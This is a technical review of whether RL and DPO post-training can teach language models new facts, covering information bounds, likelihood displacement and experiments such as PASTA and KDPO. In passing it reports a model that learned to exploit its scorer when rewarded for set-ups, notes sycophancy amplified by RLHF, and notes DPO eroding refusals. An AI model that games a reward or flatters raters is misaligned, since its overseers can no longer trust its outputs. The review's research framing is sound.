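When a model is right less than half the time, it can learn more from reading the correct answer than from having a guess scored, and the gap grows as correct guesses become rarer. When it is right more than half the time, the score can provide more information. At 90% accuracy, for example, a score can carry 0.47 bits and the written answer only 0.15. Scoring is therefore a reasonable way to make a model reliable on a fact it already gets right some of the time, but a very poor way to teach it a fact it lacks.

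The form of the feedback matters as much as its size. Someone who can ask any yes-or-no question can find one date among 67,200 in about 16 questions by halving the possibilities each time. A model in training can only submit complete dates, and nearly every score eliminates just one of them. Eight different guesses at one date can produce only nine patterns of scores, because at most one guess is right, so the group carries at most 3.2 bits. The note *sft v rl* (2025) likewise calculates that the information from a group grows with the logarithm of its size. Partial credit could help a great deal. The 67,200 dates combine 200 years, 12 months and 28 days, so if a grader marked each part separately, a systematic search would need at most 200 guesses.

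A few bits can still change a model's behaviour greatly. Morris and colleagues improved a model's accuracy on word problems with a 13-parameter update that holds only 208 bits, although training supplied up to 90,000 scores (7,500 problems, four samples each, three passes over the data). They suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, perhaps by giving longer answers. They warn that their findings may not extend beyond mathematics.

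*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative blog post, offers a more general reply to the bit-counting argument. Reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within ten steps, which would be hard to explain if only the number of bits mattered. The post's explanation is that every bit of a reward concerns success at the task, while most bits in a text concern other things, such as the exact choice of words. By the post's own account, this works only when the desired model is a few bits away from the starting one.

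Preference optimization seems to work for skills because a small change, such as checking each step of a calculation, can improve thousands of answers at once. It does little to teach arbitrary facts, since no such change can supply 1,000 unrelated birth dates.

### Learning a fact by rewarded guessing

Rewards can nevertheless teach a new fact when there are few possible answers. Suppose a grader can check the day and month of Anya's birthday, which the model has not learned. The model is missing 8.5 bits of information. If it spreads its guesses evenly over 365 days, a group of eight includes the right day about 2% of the time, and the chance of at least one hit over 100 visits to the prompt is 89%. When a group contains one correct guess, the mean reward is 1/8, so that guess has an advantage of 7/8 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1/8 (before any division by the standard deviation).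 The update makes the right day more likely, so the model samples it more often, and each success reinforces it further.

At the end of training, the model has stored a fact that appeared in none of its training documents. The information came from the grader, even though its output never included the date. So reinforcement learning can teach a model a fact it did not already store, though the claim that it only brings out stored knowledge may be a good description of most actual training runs.

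The process is slow and rather fragile. A model that always guesses January 1 will never hit July 9, so the guesses have to vary. GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight wrong guesses, because each guess gets zero advantage and the model remains just as likely to repeat it. Each person also needs a separate search, so just reaching the first correct guess for each of 1,000 people would take about 46,000 groups, while SFT could present all the dates in 1,000 sentences. Even then, the model may only have memorized a reply to one particular prompt, as it may after SFT.

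*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blogger's report on a small experiment, measured the difference directly. The blogger trained small neural networks to memorize one random value out of N, with ten runs per condition. Supervised networks, which received the correct value, needed 2 episodes whatever N was. Networks that received only a right-or-wrong reward needed 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500. These counts are close to what blind guessing would give.

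A third group of networks received a reward for getting closer to the target. They needed 7,004 episodes for N = 10 and did not finish within 10,000 for the larger values. The author attributes this to the networks getting stuck on answers that earned partial credit, so a graded reward does not guarantee faster learning. The experiment provides little evidence about language models, because when the author tried to repeat it with one, only 3 of 120 runs succeeded, and the supervised runs failed as well. The original experiment also involved just one value at a time, with nothing else to learn or forget.

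### What outcome rewards add in practice

Released models give some idea of how often rewards lead to something new. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) took 20 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that had been trained with rewards for correct final answers, and compared them with the reasoning models they started from. Each model had eight attempts at each physics or mathematics problem, with a limit on answer length.

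Yang divides each change in accuracy into three parts. "Finishing" is the part due to completing an answer within the limit. "Reliability" is the part due to being right more often once the answer is complete. "Reach" is the part from problems on which the starting model completed all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped. The subtraction is needed because a model can fail all eight attempts at a problem it sometimes solves.

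On the main physics set, at each model's training limit, finishing added an average of 1.7 percentage points, reliability added 2.6 and reach added 0.3. Reach added no more than 2.1 points for any model on any of the four test sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. Only five still showed a real difference in physics after further sampling or a closer reading, and the starting model solved many of the others when given more attempts.

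The definition of reach is strict because it excludes gains on problems that the starting model never solved if it left even one attempt unfinished. Those gains count as finishing or reliability instead. They make up about a tenth of the gain in most of the models that Yang rechecked, and about a third in those whose starting model often reached the length limit. Counting them as reach would raise reach above 2 points for only one model.

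Yang then tried to teach an 8-billion-parameter model knowledge it was missing, namely which principles apply and which effects matter in physical problems it almost never solved. Some training runs put a hint in the prompt, and others used a teacher's full derivation or practice at writing out the set-up. With hints, the share of correct set-up claims rose from 55% to 92% during training. On new problems without hints, the test detected no improvement over a model trained on rewards alone. When another run rewarded the set-up directly, the model learned to exploit the scorer.

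Repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the solve rate on those problems from 10% to 28%, but it did not improve results on the other 293 hard problems or the held-out set. Reward raised the solve rate on a problem only once the model had sampled a success on it, which is also how rewarded guessing works. The runs were short, at most 60 updates, and most methods were run only once, so slower effects remain possible. Physics problems also differ from isolated facts, because a physical principle could in theory carry over from one problem to another, whereas nobody would expect Anya's birthday to help with someone else's. If rewards rarely spread knowledge even where it could transfer, they are less likely to work for facts that a model must learn one by one. The experiments described later, in which plain GRPO fails on unseen facts, fit this expectation.

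### Human preferences and answer keys

Most of this evidence comes from training with checked answers, whereas RLHF uses a learned reward, but the training is otherwise much the same. Dymetman treats GRPO as optimizing the same combination of reward and KL penalty as RLHF, although some recent recipes drop the penalty. The solution, the KL bound and the need to sample an answer before reinforcing it therefore apply to both.

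A reward model outputs a real number, so it will almost never give eight false birth dates exactly the same score. The advantages are then not zero, and training moves the model towards whichever false answer scored highest, perhaps because its wording was more confident. A learned reward therefore avoids empty updates, but it does not necessarily provide any information about the date. In principle, a 32-bit reward can carry up to 32 bits per answer, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

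*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives how much any behaviour changes at the optimum. Let g(y) be 1 if an answer states the correct date and 0 otherwise. With β as defined above, the frequency of correct dates changes by

Cov_p(g(y), exp(r(y)/β)) / Z

where the covariance is over the reference model's own answers. Correct dates become more common only if, among the answers that the reference model already gives, the ones with the correct date tend to earn more. A reward model that knows the date can produce that correlation. One that doesn't know it will produce a correlation only by accident, for instance if correct answers also happen to be better written.

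A language model receives only scores for its own answers, though the rater or reward model may well have information it lacks. A rater can look up Anya's birth date, and a reward model may have learned it from comparisons that included it. But if the language model generates two wrong dates, even a rater who has her birth certificate can only choose between them, and a single comparison provides at most one bit of information.

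It is puzzling that reward models help at all, since training one on human comparisons cannot add information to those comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* investigates why they do. In one experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained with DPO to summarize forum posts, and GPT-4o preferred its summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time. A second pass over the same comparisons raised this to 52.2%. Training instead on the model's own new summaries, ranked by a reward model trained on those same comparisons, raised it to 59.3%.

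The paper's explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one, so the comparisons produce a good reward model sooner than a good summarizer, and the reward model can then guide the summarizer's training. It tests this on a task where judging should be no easier than writing. The reward was the word overlap with a human summary that the model was never given, so judging perfectly would require having memorized all of those summaries. The reward model's advantage disappeared on this task, with an overlap score of 0.352 against 0.354 for DPO alone.

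An unseen birth date is much more like the second task. Nobody can check it by reasoning, and a reward model can recognize the correct date only if it has already stored that date. But when a model has stored a fact and seldom produces it, recognizing the right answer may be easier than recalling it, and a reward can reinforce that answer when the model does produce it.

In experiments with answer keys, failures are therefore better evidence about preference training than successes are. An answer key is about the most favourable grader for teaching facts, since its scores are always correct and don't depend on style. If training with one fails because the model never samples the right answer, training with a learned reward on the same samples will probably fail too, unless that reward gives useful partial credit. But a model that becomes more accurate when trained with an answer key might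 not do so when trained on human preferences, because raters can prefer a fluent falsehood to a plain correct answer.

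## What DPO learns when someone else writes the preferred answer

In RLHF, a language model trains on its own answers, so it can learn a date it doesn't know only through the scores those answers receive. DPO can also train on answers that a person or another model wrote, and those answers may state the date. The model may still fail to learn it, because the DPO loss depends on how likely the two answers in a pair are relative to each other, not on how likely either one is.

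### The loss and its gradient

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the RLHF optimum, q_opt, and solved it for the reward, with p again the reference model:

r(y) = β log(q_opt(y)/p(y)) + β log Z

They combined this with the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which a rater prefers answer c to answer d with probability σ(r(c) − r(d)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The subtraction removes Z, which nobody can compute in practice. Putting the model in training, q, in place of the optimum gives the loss for a pair with chosen answer c and rejected answer d:

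m = log(q(c)/p(c)) − log(q(d)/p(d))

L = −log σ(βm)

The margin m is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability since the start of training, minus the same change for the rejected answer. At the start q equals p, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Each training step then moves the weights in the direction

β σ(−βm) [∇ log q(c) − ∇ log q(d)]

The first term in the brackets makes the chosen answer more likely, and the second makes the rejected answer less likely. The factor σ(−βm) scales the step. It starts at 0.5, approaches 1 if training moves the pair the wrong way, and approaches 0 as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this factor.

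The weighting factor in DPO's gradient measures how wrongly the model ranks a pair only relative to the reference model. At the start of training, when the two models are identical, the pair has a weight of 0.5 whether the model gives a false birth date 10,000 times the probability of the true one or already prefers the true date.

### When DPO matches RLHF

If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the pairs cover all possible answers, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. Real pairs cover very few answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can minimize the DPO loss however it divides the remaining probability among answers outside the pairs. If the pairs about Anya mention only two dates, the DPO loss can be just as low when most of the probability is on a third date. RLHF doesn't have this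 problem because its penalty applies to everything the model might write.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, add another condition, which has to hold for every pair:

log p(c) − log p(d) > −(r(c) − r(d))/β

Suppose the reference model gives Anya's true birth date a probability of one in a million and a false date one in a hundred. The left side is then −9.2. If the true date's reward is 1 higher and β is 0.1, the right side is −10, so the condition holds and the optimal model is about twice as likely to give the true date as the false one. If the reward difference is only 0.5, the condition fails and the false date remains about 67 times as likely as the true one.

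Kim and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF share an optimum, and neither their proof nor the derivation above needs the condition. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the two methods have different objectives whenever the condition fails therefore seems too strong. The condition is more useful as a test of whether the shared optimum ranks the chosen answer first. The optimum often doesn't when that answer states something very improbable under the reference model, as a new fact usually is.

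Yang and colleagues also point out that the gradient weakens before the model ranks the preferred answer higher. Suppose the preferred answer is a long reply by an outside writer, and its log-probability starts 40 nats below that of the model's own reply. With β at 0.1, the weight on the pair's gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.018 by the time the two replies are equally likely.

### A label or a text

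In Rafailov and colleagues' standard recipe, the reference model writes both answers and people choose between them. The training pair adds only their choice, since the model could already produce both answers. If both give a wrong date, that choice doesn't help the model learn the right one.

A person or a stronger model can write the right date into the chosen answer, so the model being trained never has to guess it. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits the DPO gradient into weighted SFT on the chosen answer and the reverse of SFT on the rejected one. If the chosen answer is "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", the first part raises the probability of those tokens just as SFT on the same sentence would.

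Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive what the model should learn from such pairs. Let w(y) be the probability that the writer of the chosen answers gives to an answer, and l(y) the same for the rejected answers. If the two are drawn independently, the optimum is proportional to

p(y) (w(y)/l(y))^(1/β)

When β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, l equals p and the optimum is w. The trained model would then give every answer the same probability as the outside writer does, including answers with facts the model had never seen. So DPO can, in principle, teach a model new facts.

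Pan and colleagues also study a version in which the chosen answers stay fixed while the current model keeps producing new rejected ones. If every pair has the same weight, this is equivalent to SFT on the chosen answers. ∇ log q(d) averages to zero over a model's own samples, so the downward pushes cancel and only the upward push on the chosen text remains. In their experiments, better chosen answers consistently improved the model, while the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. Those experiments measured the general quality of answers, so they support the comparison with SFT but don't show that the model learned any facts.

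Most DPO datasets fix both answers in advance, so the downward pushes don't cancel, and they can undo much of what the model learns from the chosen text.

### A lower loss and a less likely fact

Suppose β is 0.1 and the chosen answer consists only of Anya's birth date. During training its log-probability falls by 5, and that of the rejected date falls by 20. The margin is −5 − (−20) = 15, so βm is 1.5 and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.201. By this measure training has gone well, yet the true date is now about 150 times less likely than before. Several quite different outcomes have exactly the same loss:

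| Change in log-probability, true date | Change in log-probability, rejected date | DPO loss | Effect on the true date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | None |
| +10 | −5 | 0.201 | 22,000 times more likely |
| 0 | −15 | 0.201 | None |
| −5 | −20 | 0.201 | 150 times less likely |

SFT would not permit the last outcome, since its loss is the negative log-probability of the chosen answer and would have risen by 5.

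Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". They produced it in about the simplest setting possible, where each prompt contained a statement and the model had to agree or disagree with a single token. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained the model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times for each pair of tokens. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03 on average, but most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of the opposite answer, "Yes", rose.

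This is surprising, because if a model could adjust each token's score separately, DPO would always raise the chosen token here. Only two scores appear in the margin, and training would raise one and lower the other. But a real model computes the scores from a shared hidden state. Let W_z be the row of the output layer that produces the score for token z. Razin and colleagues show that the log-probability of the chosen token c falls faster the larger this quantity is:

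W_c · W_d + Σ q(z) W_z · (W_c − W_d)

The sum runs over all tokens other than c and d. The first part is large when the chosen and rejected tokens are similar. Training moves the hidden state along W_c − W_d. For "No" and "Never", the subtraction removes much of the disagreement they have in common, and what is left may point towards "Yes".

For longer answers, they derived the similarity score S_c · S_d − |S_c|², where S_c is the sum of the model's hidden states over the chosen answer and S_d is the sum over the rejected one. They ranked the pairs in two common preference datasets by this score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs. The chosen answers lost more probability in subsets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring subsets. Edit distance, which counts changed characters or words, did not predict the loss of probability.

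Two identical answers score zero, which is the highest possible score when the sums are equally large. A pair that differs only in a date therefore counts as very similar and is a likely candidate for displacement. Displacement does no harm if the probability moves to "2 October 1996", but if it moves to another date, the model becomes less likely to give the correct one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about mathematics, where displacement is harmful because only a few responses are correct.

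### Squeezing probability onto the favourite

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found a second mechanism, which they call the squeezing effect. It occurs when training lowers the probability of a token that was already unlikely. The update raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so most of the probability taken from the unlikely token goes to the most likely one.

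Suppose a model choosing among four dates assigns 80% probability to one false date, 15% to another, 4.9% to the rejected date and 0.1% to the true date. A single large step (of size 1 on the scores) against the rejected date cuts that date's probability to 1.0%. The most likely false date rises to 90%, the other false date falls to 8.8%, and the true date falls to 0.05%, although the step did not target it. Full DPO also pushes up the chosen answer, which offsets some of this effect. Once the two answers diverge, the offset is incomplete because the two pushes apply to different contexts.

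Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets in which other models or people had written the answers. On 500 of the prompts, they tracked the chosen answer, the rejected answer, paraphrases of both and unrelated texts. All of them became less likely during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen answer. The combined log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. During SFT, the log-probability of the chosen answers had risen only from −130 to −90.

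The paraphrases are the closest these experiments come to testing facts, because a fact stays the same however it is worded. Paraphrases of the chosen answer lost probability faster than the chosen answer itself, but more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected answer. The relative preference therefore carried over to new wordings, even though every wording became less likely. If invented facts behave the same way, a model could learn to rank the true date above the rejected one and still answer with a third date that was already more likely before training.

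But a single-step analysis can't describe a whole training run. Wang and colleagues took a model's answers at the end of DPO and checked which part of the gradient had pushed the model towards them at earlier points in training. On prompts like those in the training data, it was mainly the part from the chosen answers. On a related set of prompts, the chosen part led at first, but later the rejected part took over and the chosen part pushed the model away from its final answers. DPO therefore looks rather like SFT on familiar prompts, though the final answers weren't necessarily correct.

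The size of the effect also varies. *ACPO* (2026) tracked β log(q/p) while training an image-and-text model. Under standard DPO, the value for chosen answers rose, then fell to about +2, while the value for rejected answers fell to −25. The chosen answers were still more likely than under the reference model, but nearly all of the margin between the two came from making the rejected answers less likely.

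### Changing the loss or the data

The most direct remedy is to add SFT on the chosen answer to the DPO loss:

L_total = L − λ log q(c)

In the worked example, the DPO loss fell by 0.49 while the log-probability of the true date fell by 5. If the loss also included the negative log-probability of the true date, weighted by λ, the total would have risen for any λ above about 0.1. The idea of adding such a term is older than the name "displacement". SLiC-HF and RRHF, two ranking methods that Liu and colleagues describe alongside DPO, already include one.

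Razin and colleagues compared adding an SFT term with filtering the data. They trained two instruct models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers that each model had written itself. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Adding the SFT term prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusals further. DPO on human-labelled answers from a varied set of other models also caused no displacement.

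These results complicate Ren and Sutherland's case for on-policy pairs, which is that a model gives its own rejected answers a fair amount of probability, so lowering that probability causes less squeezing. That may well be true, but Razin and colleagues' on-policy pairs caused severe displacement because the two answers in each pair were so alike, and their externally written pairs caused none. How much the answers differ seems to matter at least as much as who wrote them.

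On-policy pairs replace the outside writer's answer with one of the model's own, which also removes the new fact. Developers still have good reason to use them. Kim and colleagues replaced the chosen answers in a public dataset with the model's own samples, picked by a reward model. The resulting model beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons, and in 58.6% after a second round.

Ren and Sutherland kept the original pairs but first ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Before DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the baseline's 47% of the time. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred them 69% of the time and Claude 60%. This procedure would be odd for factual corrections, because the first stage teaches the model the false date along with the true one.

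Among the other remedies, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the divergence from which the loss is derived, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimizer. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that keeps the total probability of each pair roughly constant. It also finds that unlikely tokens, which would include the digits of an unfamiliar date, dominate the gradient. All three methods may stop DPO from making a new fact less likely. Of the remedies here, only the SFT term directly makes the fact more likely, and much of the teaching then comes from ordinary imitation.

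### Style and length

Even without displacement, other differences between the two answers can limit how much the model learns about the date. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the margin can grow at any token. Suppose an outside writer's answer has 200 tokens, and the model raises each token's log-probability by 0.1 nats by adopting the writer's style. If the rejected answer's log-probability doesn't change, the margin grows to 20 nats, the loss falls to 0.127 and the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12. Raising the date's probability from one in a million to near certainty would take another 13.8 nats, and each step towards it is now about a quarter as strong.

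The style also appears in every pair the writer contributed, while Anya's birthday may appear in only one. Ren and Sutherland found that training on one ChatGPT answer made other ChatGPT answers more likely, almost regardless of their content. A model can therefore learn a stronger model's style from thousands of pairs before it learns much from any single pair. In Pan and colleagues' formula, anything more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones raises an answer's probability, whether it is a correct date, a bulleted list or a confident tone. At the optimum the model would learn all of them, but training usually stops well before that, when an answer with a false date in the right style already gets most of the increase in probability.

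Length also matters. Liu and colleagues list length bias among the known problems of DPO, and Razin and colleagues found that pairs with high similarity scores often had a longer rejected answer. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the products between hidden states of different answers were positive, so every extra token in the rejected answer tends to raise the similarity score. A natural correction, rejecting the model's long, fluent and false biography of Anya in favour of one short sentence with the right date, creates the kind of pair most likely to make that sentence less probable.

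The two answers could use the same wording and differ only in the date. The text before the date then cancels out of the loss, and neither style nor length can produce the margin. But this also makes the answers as similar as possible, which is when Razin and colleagues expect the most displacement.

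## Experiments that try to teach unseen facts

Several teams have used DPO or GRPO to help teach models facts that were missing from their pretraining data, and some report large gains in accuracy. But in nearly all of these experiments, the teams also trained the model at some stage to imitate text that gave the correct answers, so a gain alone doesn't show that the preferences or rewards supplied the facts.

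### News articles in three stages

In *PASTA*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) tried to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the contents of 128 Japanese articles on culture and entertainment. The articles dated from May to July 2024, after the model's pretraining data ended in December 2023. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 200 paraphrases of each article and 50 questions and answers about it.

Each round of training had three stages. Continued pretraining used the 25,600 paraphrases, and SFT used the 6,400 questions and answers. DPO then used the same questions, with GPT-4.1-mini's answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer after SFT as the rejected response. At the end of each round, the model answered 100 newly written questions about the same articles. Before training, it had scored 2%.

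| Stages in each round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 6 | Mean of rounds 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 54% | 65% | 67% | 64.0% |
| No continued pretraining | 9% | 22% | 29% | 22.7% |
| No SFT | 30% | 17% | 16% | 20.5% |
| No DPO | 25% | 40% | 35% | 35.2% |
| SFT alone | 7% | 16% | 18% | 13.7% |

With 100 questions, sampling error alone is about 10 points either way when accuracy is near 50%. The first-round difference between 25% and 30% could therefore easily be due to chance, but both scores are well below 54%. The full method peaked at 68% in the fifth round. None of the comparisons used DPO alone.

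The low first-round score without continued pretraining suggests that the model learned most of the facts from the paraphrases. But continued pretraining could also change the weights much more than the other stages could. DPO ran for 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, while continued pretraining ran for 300 steps at a rate 50 times higher. If the total change is roughly proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps, continued pretraining could move the weights about 75 times as far as DPO.

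The model did learn some facts without the paraphrases. In the third, fourth and sixth rounds, SFT and DPO together reached 29 to 32%, compared with 9 to 18% for SFT alone. DPO's chosen answers state the facts, so DPO may have helped mainly by giving the model more correct text to imitate.

Accuracy within each round suggests that DPO also did something other than store facts. In the first round, accuracy on a sample of the training questions rose from 14% after continued pretraining to 38% after SFT and 67% after DPO. From the second round on, SFT lowered accuracy by 9 to 28 points each time, and DPO then raised it to between 63% and 71%. It seems unlikely that the model kept forgetting the facts during six minutes of SFT and storing them again during 22 minutes of DPO.

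One question asked which three songs by the singer Fujii Kaze had topped a Thai chart in a week of April 2024. After SFT, the model named the right songs in the right order, but falsely added that one had been number one for six weeks. The judge, also GPT-4.1-mini, counted any false detail as an error. After DPO, the model named only the three songs, and the judge marked the answer correct. In this case, DPO changed what the model said about a fact it could already recall.

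Using more questions per article raised accuracy a great deal. With 500, accuracy on new questions reached 74% after one round and 82% after two, but with five it never exceeded 49% in eight rounds. Each article had only about 500 characters, so the 500 questions must have covered the same few facts many times. The 82% is good evidence that the model could recall those facts in new wordings, but the model had also seen them as text in all three stages.

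### Correct answers on the rejected side

PASTA always uses the model's answer after SFT as the rejected one, even when that answer is right. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) examines what happens when most of the rejected answers are right. Yamamoto and Kawahara intended continued pretraining to store the facts and DPO only to make them easier to recall.

Their first test used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about 265 long texts, many of them short stories. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about the relations between the people, places and things in those texts. Its accuracy without access to the texts rose from 41.2% to 56.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. They then built 52,582 pairs for DPO, using a reference answer from GPT-5-mini as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. GPT-5-mini rated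 about two thirds of the rejected answers factually correct.

In one pair, the question was how the character Charlie, the last man on Earth, responds to the Chrysler Building in a ruined city. Both answers correctly gave option C, that he finds its grandeur hollow without living people. The chosen answer had 76 words and the rejected one 116. DPO can increase the margin on such a pair only through differences in wording, length or format, and it makes a correct answer less likely. Across the dataset, the rejected answer was longer in at least 98% of pairs, so the training signal consistently favored brevity and only occasionally concerned the facts.

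Style-debiased DPO swaps the chosen and rejected answers in the pairs where both are correct. Let p be the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong, and let w be the weight on each swapped pair. Suppose that the margin in every pair is the sum of a part due to facts and a part due to style, and that the style part is the same in all pairs. At the start of training, the total push on style from N pairs is then proportional to

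Np − wN(1 − p)

The net push on style is zero when w = p/(1 − p). If a third of the rejected answers are wrong, w is one half. Out of 300 pairs, 100 then push the model towards the reference style at full weight, and 200 push it away at half weight. These effects cancel, leaving the factual differences in the first 100 pairs. Dropping the other 200 would work less well, because the remaining 100 differ in style as well as in facts.

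The second test, AToKE, uses 8,819 facts that changed over time, such as the footballer Brian Kidd's club, which changed from Manchester United to Arsenal in 1974. The model must give the old or the new fact depending on the period in the question. Here continued pretraining used paraphrased statements of both facts, and questions and answers about them. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this stage alone raised accuracy from 8.6% to 88.5%.

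| Model and test | Rejected answers already correct | After continued pretraining | After standard DPO | After style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, QuALITY | about 66% | 56.2% | 56.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AToKE | 85% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, AToKE | 87% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemma4-E2B, AToKE | 27% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

The QuALITY figures for both kinds of DPO are the best found across several learning rates and stopping points. At the original DPO paper's learning rate, standard DPO never exceeded 52.8%. Style-debiased DPO averaged 58.6% over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so the improvement on QuALITY is real but modest. The AToKE gains are much larger but come from one seed.

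Style did not cancel out over the whole of training. On QuALITY, the model's average answer grew from 28 words after continued pretraining to 200 at the best point of style-debiased DPO, while standard DPO shortened it to 15. In the longer answers, the model usually recalled parts of the story before choosing an option, which may well explain much of the gain. By the end of training, 14% of answers repeated text until they reached the length limit.

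Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that preference training improved recall and added no new knowledge. They argue mainly that standard DPO used the same reference answers and gained nothing. But standard DPO could have failed because of the style problem, even if the reference answers contained facts the model lacked. Style-debiased DPO raises the probability of the reference answer for exactly the questions the model got wrong, so it is well suited to teaching missing facts. Some of Gemma's 23-point gain could have come from learning such facts.

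The paper also uses the KL bound for the RLHF optimum to derive a limit on how much stored knowledge can change. The derivation assumes that what a model stores depends only on the probabilities of its answers, so the limit doesn't distinguish between storing a fact and being able to recall it.

Preference training can also replace one fact with another. On questions about new facts with an explicit period, Qwen3-8B gained 725 correct answers and lost 1,001. It gave the answer to a different case in the dataset in 72% of the losses, and the old fact about the right person in only 5%. These errors show that the model's recall of particular facts changed, but they don't show whether the earlier associations were still in its weights.

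### Editing facts with preference pairs

*Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (Rozner, Battash and colleagues, 2024) introduces KDPO, an earlier method that trains on new facts using only a preference loss, without continued pretraining or SFT. Each edit consists of a prompt and a new answer, and the aim is to change that one answer without disturbing the model's other knowledge.

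KDPO can train a model to complete "Lionel Messi was born in the city of" with the false answer "Milan, Italy" instead of its usual "Rosario, Argentina". It builds the rejected answer from the model's most likely token at each position, given the earlier tokens of the new answer. After "Milan", the model already predicts "Italy", so that word is the same in the chosen and rejected answers and cancels out of the loss. Training therefore changes the choice of city without weakening the link between Rosario and Argentina.

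The model trains on the pair for eight steps, then generates a new rejected answer, and repeats this for up to ten cycles. Training stops when the model's own predictions match the target, which took 29 steps on average. Regenerating the rejected answer gives some protection against likelihood displacement, because if probability moves from Rosario to a third city, that city becomes the next rejected answer.

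Rozner and colleagues made 100 edits in sequence and tested the model after the last one. The table gives averages over four datasets. "Success" covers the edited prompts and rephrasings of them, and "locality" measures how well the model preserved unrelated knowledge. The SFT baseline trained one layer on the target answers. ROME and MEMIT are editing methods that calculate a change to particular weight matrices.

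| Method | Llama-2-7B, success | Llama-2-7B, locality | Llama-3-8B, success | Llama-3-8B, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDPO | 92.8% | 50.8% | 90.2% | 41.7% |
| SFT on one layer | 93.1% | 32.8% | 87.7% | 10.6% |
| ROME | 19.3% | 7.0% | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| MEMIT | 35.9% | 13.1% | not tested | not tested |

KDPO and SFT were about equally good at making the edits, but KDPO changed fewer of the model's unrelated outputs, which is measured by locality. The advantage was similar after 500 edits, when Llama-3-8B had a locality of 35.2% with KDPO and 11.4% with SFT. The edit success rates were 87.4% with KDPO and 81.8% with SFT.

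The comparison with ordinary DPO is more informative about whether preference training can teach facts. On edits that replaced true facts with false ones, ordinary DPO had a success rate of 88.5% on Llama-2-7B after 100 edits and 80.6% after 500. The model is very unlikely to have learned these false answers in pretraining, so preference training evidently can put a new association into the weights when the chosen answer states it.

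This is compatible with DPO's weak results in PASTA because the training differed. KDPO used a learning rate 100 times higher than PASTA's and repeated each short edit until the model produced the target, whereas PASTA made one pass per round over thousands of longer answers. The editing results show what DPO can do with enough training on one fact, while PASTA is closer to an ordinary post-training run.

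The success rates probably overstate how well the edited models could answer unaided. For the target "Columbus Blue Bombers", one model's reported output after ordinary DPO was "Olympicus Blue Jackbers". This odd mixture suggests that the test, like the training, supplied the correct earlier tokens at each position. A model can do well on such a test by predicting most of a name's tokens when given the correct ones before them.

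Llama-2-7B was worse at using the new facts than at repeating them. After 100 edits, it averaged 52.4% with KDPO and 50.6% with SFT on questions that used another name for the subject, reversed the relation or required a further step. KDPO's preference loss preserved more of the model's other knowledge than SFT did, but made the new facts only slightly more usable.

### New versions of programming libraries

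Software gives a more practical test, because a library can change a function's arguments after a model's training data end. In *CODESYNC*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) collected changes to 220 functions, methods and initializers from six Python libraries. One is NumPy's "full" function, which creates an array filled with a given value. Its arguments had changed by version 2.1.

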